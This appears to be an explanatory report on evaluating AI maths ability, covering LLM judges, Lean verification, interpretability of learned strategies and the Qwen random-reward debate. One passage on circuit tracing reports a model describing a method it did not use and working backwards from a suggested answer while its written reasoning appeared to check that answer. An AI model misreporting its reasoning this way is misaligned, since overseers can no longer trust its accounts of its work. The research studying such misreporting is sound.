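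weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The experts' marks had a weighted kappa of 0.76. This measure of agreement weights each disagreement by the square of the difference in marks, so a 4-point difference counts 16 times as much as a 1-point difference. The experts gave exactly the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within one point on 85%. With standard grading methods, no judge model reached a kappa of 0.70, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best result without those two aids was 0.53.

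Three of the four models that Ospanov and colleagues examined most closely were too generous. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2. Asking Gemini to defend every possible mark before choosing one raised its weighted kappa from about 0.45 to 0.63. This method needs a reference solution, so it does not work for new theorems.

MathArena had much better results when it used three models to mark the 2026 USAMO and had people review every solution:

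| Author of the proofs | Score after human review | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

GPT-5.4 almost matched the final human scores, but the human review came after the automated grading, and the grades may have influenced reviewers who saw them. The solutions also came directly from models, whereas Ospanov and colleagues designed their errors to be subtle, which probably made those errors harder to find.

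Generous judges can hide differences between models. Human graders scored GPT-5.4's proofs 48 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, but Gemini scored them only 29 points higher. A bias towards its own proofs cannot explain the smaller gap, because Gemini overrated Claude's proofs by more than its own. Weak proofs contain more errors for a lenient judge to miss, so such a judge can also understate the improvement when a new version of a model writes better proofs.

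Adding more judges does not remove errors they share. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Two separate model-based evaluations had credited its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof only one point.

### Translating a proof into Lean

Lean removes the need to judge whether an argument sounds convincing. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, earlier results and permitted axioms. An evaluator still has to decide what the accepted proof establishes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, recommends a series of checks, which the Lean community has summarised as four conditions:

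1. The Lean statement says the same as the theorem in ordinary language.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement, and not a similar one.
4. The proof itself is valid.

For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version that says "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This false version has no valid proof, but a mistranslation that made a theorem too easy could have one.

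Checking a proof costs much less than writing one in Lean. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that systems built for formal proofs can cost over $50 per problem. Very long proofs need powerful computers even for checking. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, but the code compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

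Models have become much better at writing Lean. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 proved 17.1% of the statements that MathArena had taken from recent research papers. *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 of 56 research-level tasks on another benchmark in November. The benchmarks differ, so the two figures do not measure the improvement exactly.

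### Translations that correct the mistakes

When an evaluator uses Lean to grade a model's existing solution, the translation has to preserve the solution's errors. A translator trained to produce provable statements may repair them instead. For example, it might add "x is not 0" to the cancelling solution. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*.

They tested for it in four stages:

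1. They took 12,784 steps from ProcessBench solutions that people had marked as free of errors.
2. A language model altered each step slightly to make it false.
3. Eight translation systems turned the original and altered steps into Lean statements.
4. A proving program tried to prove or refute each statement, and Lean checked the result.

If Lean accepts a proof of a translated false step, the translator has almost certainly changed its meaning. Judge models rated about 98% of the alterations as effective, so only a few of the "false" steps may have been true. Cornish and colleagues combined three kinds of failure into a minimum rate of unfaithful translation:

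minimum rate = ½ × share of correct steps made false + ½ × share of false steps made true + share of all steps with no usable translation

Two of the rates are halved because the test has equal numbers of correct and false steps. With hypothetical rates of 4%, 30% and 10%, the minimum would be 2 + 15 + 10 = 27%. The true rate could be higher, because the proving program may fail to prove or disprove a statement, and a translation can change the meaning of a step without changing whether it is true.

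All four specialised translators often corrected errors. Goedel, the best of them at preserving correct steps, also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. One altered step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and had 51 in place of the correct 45. The translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

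General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made far fewer silent corrections than the specialised translators. They are also much larger, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from specialised training.

Average figures can hide this problem, because most steps in most solutions are correct. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that uses Lean to check students' proofs. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. It represented 96.5% of all steps faithfully, but only 81% of the incorrect steps, which a grader most needs to preserve. One kind of failure occurred when a student forgot to transpose a matrix and the translated step would not compile. The system corrected the student's mistake so that the step would compile.

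*Magenta* (2026) adds a final judge model, which compares the Lean proof with the written solution and rejects it if part of the written argument is missing. This could also catch the gap in the trial solution for x² = 5x, where Lean would accept a proof that the model never gave. But the grade then depends partly on a judge model again, so the evaluator should have people check a sample, including steps known to be wrong.

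### Machine-checked results in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and formulated its results fully in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three papers, none of them with Lean code, over a sign error.

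Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Readers should check which statement a proof file covers before treating the whole paper as machine-checked.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it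 proves that exact statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms matter because a project could "prove" anything by adding a false statement as an axiom.

These results show that work with AI models can produce valid derivations when there was no known answer to recall. They are much stronger evidence of this than a high score on old competition problems. Epoch AI has built a benchmark on the same principle. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems that were open in August 2026, all stated in Lean. Models must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

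A checked proof does not show how the model found it or how much a person contributed. The model may have worked forwards from known results, tried thousands of approaches or combined obscure theorems from the literature. Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, but the Lean code does not show this.

### When a valid proof is enough

If a proof is valid, how the model found it does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Nor does it affect safety when a program checks every result before anyone uses it, because a model that finds proofs by trial and error is then as safe to rely on as one that derives them systematically. The method may still affect the cost and how many problems the model can solve.

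A mathematician who wants to understand a result needs a proof that is clear as well as valid. On First Proof, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale translation into Lean but warn that doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

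Lean's acceptance of a proof also does not show whether a different argument for the same theorem works. Faisal describes a theorem from 2006 for which GPT-6.2 Astra wrote a Lean proof by a different route from the published one. Lean's acceptance of that proof establishes the theorem but does not check the published argument.

The objection is weakest for predicting how a model will answer new questions that nobody checks. Models usually answer routine benchmark questions without a formal proof, and often with much less computing time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the October release used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A model that proves theorems with that much computing power may still cancel x when it has to answer x² = 5x quickly.

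To find out whether an update changed how often a model's right answers have valid derivations, an evaluator would have to mark ordinary solutions from both versions, produced under the same conditions. Suppose experts mark 200 randomly chosen right answers from each version and find valid derivations for 75% of the old version's and 85% of the new version's. If the samples are independent, the 10-point difference has a 95% margin of error of 7.8 points, which is fairly good evidence that the new version's right answers have valid derivations more often.

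## Finding strategy changes inside the model and during training

Two strategies can produce the same answers and similar written solutions. Researchers who have access to a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can look for the difference in its computation. If the developer saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model made during training, researchers can also find out when the computation changed.

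Most language models are transformers, which convert each token into a list of numbers and pass it through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from other tokens, and a block called an MLP transforms the result using many small units called neurons. The values these parts produce for a given input are called activations. A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out a task.

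### Removing, replacing and tracking

The simplest experiment is to remove a part of the model, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the model then fails a task it could do before, it probably used that part.

Activation patching instead replaces a part's activation with the one it has on a different question. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, illustrate this with "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, and "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They run the second sum and save the activations, then run the first sum with one saved activation inserted. If the part matters, 158 should become less probable or 38 more probable:

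effect = ½ × [(new P(38) − old P(38)) / old P(38) + (old P(158) − new P(158)) / new P(158)]

Suppose the probability of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and that of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5.

Researchers can also repeat a measurement, such as accuracy, at every training checkpoint. A measure of how much the model relies on a particular mechanism may change much earlier than accuracy does.

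### Small networks that learn modular addition

The clearest case is modular addition, where counting restarts from 0 at a fixed number called the modulus, as on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 = 37. A network can memorise the answer for each pair of numbers in its training data or learn a procedure that works for every pair. Both strategies give perfect training accuracy.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported in *Grokking* that small networks can learn a general procedure long after they have memorised their training data. In their main example, they trained a network on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. The network was nearly perfect on that half within 1,000 steps, but it needed close to 1,000,000 steps to do as well on the other half. They named this delayed generalization "grokking". The delay grew quickly as they reduced the training data,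 and on a more complicated formula the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the equations.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs modulo 113 and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

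The trained network adds by rotating around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 8 hours is a turn of 240° and 7 hours is a turn of 210°. Together they make 450°, or one full turn plus 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The network does the same with 113 positions:

1. It converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets the frequency, or how many times the circle turns as the number runs from 0 to 113.
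2. It combines these values to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, it uses these two values to calculate cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds the results over several frequencies and chooses the c with the highest total.

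A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. The network mainly used the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing frequencies from the network's output and measuring the effect on the loss. The loss falls as the network gives correct answers a higher probability, so it can change even when accuracy does not. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy stayed the same.

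### Two progress measures

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back to the earlier checkpoints and calculated two progress measures:

restricted loss = loss after deleting everything except the five frequencies

excluded loss = loss on the training pairs after deleting only the five frequencies

Restricted loss falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss measures how well the network can answer the training pairs without that algorithm. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so deleting five frequencies should do little harm while the network still relies on memorisation.

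| | Epochs 0–1,400 | Epochs 1,400–9,400 | Epochs 9,400–14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Interpretation | The network memorises | The general algorithm forms | Training removes the memorised answers |

The network changed its method over about 8,000 epochs while its training and test losses both stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only when the memorised answers faded, after the general algorithm had formed.

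The network kept changing after reaching perfect training accuracy because training included weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters. The general algorithm needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks in this study did not generalise. However, Power and colleagues trained their division example without weight decay, so it cannot be the only possible cause.

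A benchmark whose questions have all leaked is like the training pairs here. A model could keep scoring 100% on it while changing from recalling answers to deriving them. New questions would eventually reveal the change, as the test pairs did, but they might do so late.

The two measures do not give an early warning that evaluators could use on other models. Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the finished network to learn which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when test accuracy would jump.

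### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Language models do not necessarily learn a single algorithm for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues tested four open models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, on short sums answered without written reasoning. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of the correct answers.

Many of these neurons each followed a simple rule. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made answers in that range more likely. Others responded when, for example, one of the numbers was even. A program matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. Each rule contributes a little to the right answer, and Nikankin and colleagues call the combination a "bag of heuristics".

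To test this account, the researchers removed all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on sums where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than it fell on other sums. The model still solved most of the sums because other rules supported the same answers.

They then examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B between steps 23,000 and 143,000. The rules accumulated gradually, and at every checkpoint, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. So the model seems to have improved without switching methods. An earlier switch is possible, because the analysis began at the first checkpoint that was good at arithmetic.

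*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposed a different account. It found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and argued that the models add by rotating it, much like the small networks. The two accounts may partly describe the same computation. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an addition module that solves 6 + 8 by separately finding the sum's remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 (0, 4 and 4). A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 could be implementing a narrow rule or detecting a position on a circle.

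### Changes with the length of the numbers

A model may also switch methods between questions of the same type. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2b addition problems in 64 classes, one for each combination of digit lengths from one to eight in the two numbers. They used activation patching to measure the importance of every attention head in each class, then compared the results across classes.

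The classes formed three groups: those where both numbers have the same length, those where one number has a single digit, and all others. The important heads were similar within each group but differed between groups. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model changes its algorithm, but they only hypothesise what the algorithms are.

The evidence for different algorithms is weak. Sun and colleagues patched only attention heads, but Nikankin and colleagues found that MLPs had more effect on arithmetic. Changing the length of the numbers also moves their digits to different places in the prompt, so a model might need different heads to collect the digits and still add them the same way.

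### Competing algorithms in one network

A network can also combine several algorithms in proportions that change during training. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt. Park, Lubana and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, each a table of the probabilities of moving between ten states.

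A network can predict the next state by retrieving the chains from training that best match the sequence so far, or by estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either approach can count single states or transitions between states, which gives four algorithms. Park and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of the four to the network's predictions, much like the mixture models that estimate strategy shares from a model's answers.

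With 64 chains in training, the network first learned to estimate transitions from the sequence, a method that also works on new chains. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly shifted towards retrieving the training chains. Its predictions on familiar chains kept improving smoothly, but those on new chains got worse. Weights fitted only to familiar chains predicted this decline.

The strategy therefore changed in the opposite direction from the one in modular addition. More training replaced a general method with one that depended on the training data, because the data-dependent method gave a lower training loss. The fit uses only the network's outputs, but Park and colleagues also found some supporting evidence inside the network. They could reconstruct the training chains from its neurons during the retrieval phase but not while it was estimating transitions.

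### From frequency to position to the correct answer

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked strategies in much larger models. The models were asked questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" A model could choose the country it has seen more often (France) or the one in a particular position, such as the first. If it compares the areas correctly, it chooses Brazil.

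At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression that predicted the model's choices from the two countries' frequencies in the training text, their positions in the question and their true areas. They then left out one feature at a time:

importance of a feature = regression accuracy with all three features − accuracy without that feature

They first trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with different amounts of correct comparisons:

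| Share of comparisons in the training text | Sequence of dominant strategies |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, with the correct algorithm emerging from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then the correct algorithm within the first 1,000 steps |

The model trained with 1% might have memorised the comparisons, so Chan and colleagues trained another without a random fifth of the country pairs. It learned to use the areas on those pairs about as well. Making all countries about equally common in the text weakened the frequency phase and made the correct algorithm appear earlier. Because these experiments changed the data directly, they are good evidence that the data influence which strategies appear.

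The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on natural text. The 32-billion-parameter model began to use the correct algorithm after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion model after about 1 trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion models never did. Some of the nine kinds of comparison skipped a phase, but the order mostly held. At the 32-billion model's first public checkpoint, frequency was the strongest predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included most of the versions that asked for the smaller item, where choosing the more common name is usually wrong.

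The 7-billion-parameter model had nearly the same accuracy at its first public checkpoint (65.1%) and its last (64.7%), although its dominant heuristic had changed from frequency to position. Between those checkpoints, its accuracy varied widely and fell as low as 45.9%.

But the position heuristic alone cannot explain the final score. Chan and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first country would score exactly 50%. The final model must have used other information on some pairs. The regression could understate its use of that information, because frequently mentioned countries also tend to be larger, and a regression loses little accuracy when it leaves out one of two overlapping features.

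Chan and colleagues inferred the strategies from the models' choices and did not identify the circuits behind them. They changed the training data only for the small models, so the evidence about the cause is weaker for the large ones.

### Tracing circuits in larger models

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* describes a method that tries to show the steps a larger model takes to answer one prompt. Researchers build a replacement model, in which easier-to-interpret parts imitate the original MLPs. These parts produce features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. An attribution graph then shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

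Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included a step for Texas before Austin. A model that had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would have given the same answer without that step.

The graphs can also show a different method from the one the model describes. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum and another worked out that it ended in 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. On a harder problem that came with a suggested answer, the model worked backwards from that answer while its written reasoning appeared to check the answer, according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a newsletter's account of the research.

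Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs describe the replacement model, so researchers have to check important steps by changing activations in the original model.

More recent work has made tracing easier. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace neurons directly, without first training replacement parts. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group and label the features, which is slow for people to do. On questions about capitals, the language model recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning, which could help evaluators compare the stated method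 with the internal one. None of these studies measures how an update changed a model's mix of strategies on a benchmark.

### Why an internal account can be wrong

Removing part of a model can disturb several strategies at once. Suppose a model sometimes recalls a sum and sometimes calculates it, and both strategies use the same attention head to read the numbers. Removing that head would stop both, so the failure would not show which one the model had been using. Removing a part can also leave the model's answers unchanged if another strategy produces the same ones.

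Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, warn that a part removed after training can look essential only because it is entangled with other parts, so they intervened during training instead. BERT, an early language model, develops attention heads that focus on grammatically related words shortly before its grammar scores rise. When the researchers penalised this kind of attention throughout training, this rise did not occur. The penalised model also improved earlier by other means, which they interpret as a competing strategy. Intervening during training gives better evidence that the heads matter for learning grammar, but it requires training the model again.

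Finding that different parts of a model are active at two checkpoints does not show that its strategy changed either. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues in which new attention heads took over a task during training while the algorithm stayed the same.

More than one explanation may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and several algorithms could match its internal states. Larger models allow far more candidates, so passing one test does not show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

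The choice of mathematical tool can also make two strategies look more different than they are. Earlier studies suggested that networks use a messier method to multiply modulo a prime than to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent messiness to a frequency analysis designed for addition. A version suited to multiplication shows that the network converts multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so the network finds 2 × 6 by adding the exponents 2 and 3 on a circle, which gives 3⁵ = 5.

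Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings can produce different mechanisms even on modular addition. Some broad patterns do hold across model sizes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models first relied on how common each word was and then on increasingly long word sequences. But the study covers word prediction in ordinary sentences, so it is weak evidence about how models solve hard reasoning problems.

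### When the work is worth its cost

The computing time depends on the method. Chan and colleagues trained each small model in about two hours on four H100s, a type of specialised AI chip, and their regressions needed only the models' choices. Circuit tracing takes more computing time per question. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 20 minutes on one H100 for a simple question about an image. At that rate, tracing 1,000 questions for two versions of a model would take about 667 hours on one chip, not including the time needed to interpret the graphs.

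For most reported gains, new questions and perturbation tests are a better first step than examining the model's internals. They also work on closed models, whose parameters and checkpoints outsiders usually can't access. Examining internals is worthwhile when two strategies would produce the same answers on those tests and a decision depends on which one the model uses. It can also be justified when the explanation for a gain is disputed, as with Qwen models that improved after training on random rewards. Developers benefit most, because they can save checkpoints and change the training if the model starts to rely on recall instead of a general method.

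An evaluator who goes ahead should choose a narrow task and write down what results each strategy would produce before examining the model. For example, if the model derives some answers and recalls others, removing the supposed recall circuit should lower accuracy more on leaked questions than on new ones of equal difficulty. As a control, the evaluator can remove equally important parts from elsewhere in the model. If this has the same effect, the experiment has not isolated recall. If the prediction holds, the evaluator can repeat the test at several training checkpoints to see when the model's reliance on recall changed.

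## A disputed gain: Qwen models trained on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that a model can improve on a mathematics benchmark even when its training rewards are random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with RLVR, but instead of checking the final answer, they gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. After 300 training steps, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, had risen by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

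The gain amounts to 107 questions. That is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, since the 95% margin of error is about 6 points even if the two scores are treated as independent. Because the random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, the model must already have had whatever it needed for the higher score, or the test must have understated its ability at the start.

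The gain depended on the model and the benchmark. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, the rewards not based on true answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, which is at most a little over one question out of 30.

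### Solutions written as code

Shao and colleagues attributed much of the gain to a change of strategy. Before training, 65% of the model's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. For example, when asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, correctly predicted the output as 10.816653826391969 and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it were right 28.0% of the time. Under random rewards, the share with code rose gradually to as much as 95.6%, and accuracy rose with it.

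These figures reproduce the original score:

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 39.6 + 9.8 = 49.4%

A table in the paper gives 35.0% instead of 28.0%, but that would make the score 51.8%. If both accuracies stay the same, using code more often raises the score as follows:

| Share of responses with code | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 65% (before training) | 49.4% |
| 90% | 57.6% |
| 95.6% | 59.5% |
| 100% | 60.9% |

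A move to 90% code accounts for 8.2 of the 21.4 points, and even 100% code would leave the score 9.9 points short of 70.8%, so the change of mix alone cannot explain the gain. Either the model became more accurate within a strategy, or the starting accuracies poorly predict how well code works on the other questions.

### Where the extra right answers came from

Shao and colleagues also grouped the questions by whether the model used code before and after training. Their breakdown for random rewards is from step 150, when accuracy had reached 65.0%. Some of the printed group sizes do not add up, but the totals and percentages imply these counts:

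| Code before training | Code at step 150 | Questions | Right before | Right at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 268 | 164 (61.2%) | 155 (57.8%) |
| Yes | No | 57 | 34 (59.6%) | 41 (71.9%) |
| No | Yes | 142 | 34 (23.9%) | 98 (69.0%) |
| No | No | 33 | 15 (45.5%) | 31 (93.9%) |
| All | | 500 | 247 (49.4%) | 325 (65.0%) |

Questions where the model switched to code account for 64 of the 78 extra right answers. Shao and colleagues take results like this as evidence that much of the gain came from bringing out the right strategy.

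But accuracy also rose by 48.5 points on the questions where the model used no code before or after training, compared with 45.1 points on those where it switched to code. The no-code group has only 33 questions, which were easier for the model to begin with, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that many of the original responses without code had a problem that training fixed whether or not the model switched to code.

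The same counts allow the three-part split of a score change. The share of responses with code rose from 65% to 82%. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 60.9% to 61.7%, while the accuracy of the other responses rose from 28.0% to 80.0%. In percentage points, the effects are:

| Baseline | Choice | Execution | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +5.6 | +18.7 | −8.7 | +15.6 |
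| Step 150 | −3.1 | +10.0 | +8.7 | +15.6 |

The choice effect changes sign because code was more accurate than natural language before training but less accurate at step 150. The model may have reserved natural language for easier questions, which could explain part of this reversal. But the 90 questions it answered without code at step 150 had been only slightly easier for it before training, when it got 54% of them right, compared with 48% of the rest. The execution effect is larger than the choice effect with either baseline.

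With true rewards, code use also rose at first but then fell. By step 150, only 47% of responses contained code, and accuracy was 78.2%. The model could therefore improve a lot without relying more on code.

### Making the model write code

In the split above, the model chose its own strategy for each response. To test the effect of code more directly, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points, compared with 21.4 points from training on random rewards.

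This result is better evidence for the strategy explanation than the split is. If code stayed 60.9% accurate on the questions where the model normally used it, it must have been about 71% accurate on the others. That is close to the model's 69.0% accuracy at step 150 on the questions where it had switched to code. The earlier prediction of 60.9% for a model that always used code was therefore probably too low.

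Shao and colleagues also rewarded any response that contained the word "python", whether or not its answer was correct. Within 20 training steps, the model used code in over 99% of its responses, and its accuracy rose at least as much as it had with the Python prompt. Qwen2.5-7B is a general model whose responses with code were less accurate than those without, and the Python prompt lowered its accuracy from 41.6% to 22.2%.

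Penalising code gave mixed results. Rewarding a response for putting an answer in a box normally raised accuracy, but the gain disappeared when the response also had to avoid Python to earn the reward. When the researchers rewarded particular wrong answers instead, the same restriction reduced the gain on harder tests but not on MATH-500. The restriction cannot be combined with a purely random reward, because a reward that depends on whether the response contains Python is no longer random.

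### A low starting score

The Python prompt may have helped for reasons unrelated to code. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt. That implies a score of 68.8%, two points below the score after training on random rewards. The team singled out this prompt because it worked so well, so its advantage may be partly luck. But the result shows that the untrained model could score far higher than the 49.4% it got with the default prompt.

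Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this criticism of several reinforcement learning papers in a 2025 essay. They compared the papers' starting scores with official figures and with the standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In those tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, 6.5 points below the trained model's 70.8%.

The true gain may differ from 6.5 points because the two scores come from different test set-ups. A better set-up might raise the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues therefore asked researchers to publish their trained models and the models' individual responses, so that others could test both versions with the same set-up. Shao and colleagues reply that their findings hold across several prompts, although the untrained model's score varies greatly with the prompt.

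*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the low starting score to the chat template, the standard text that presents a question as part of a conversation. The untrained model had not learned to use this template, and its accuracy dropped sharply with it. The researchers found that the apparent gains from training mostly restored the score the model had without the template.

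Answer format could also explain part of the gain. Rewarding any response with a filled answer box raised MATH-500 accuracy by 13.8 points, but code use also rose in that run, so the result does not isolate the effect of format.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured the format effect by grading the same saved responses twice, once with public grading programs and once with a program that also accepts an answer stated in the text. The models had been trained with true rewards on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests in other subjects, 82% of the reported gain disappeared. On MATH-500, the format effect was close to zero for programs that read only the box. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the responses with a readable answer had a box before and after training.

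Two of the trained models in Lyu's study started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the position of the answer probably explains little of the random-reward gain. Regrading the responses from the random-reward run would settle this. Lyu's figure for boxes leaves out responses with no readable answer, so training could still have helped the model finish its responses. Shao and colleagues suggest that less repetition was one source of improvement.

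### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each test question, without the chat template, and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
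| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

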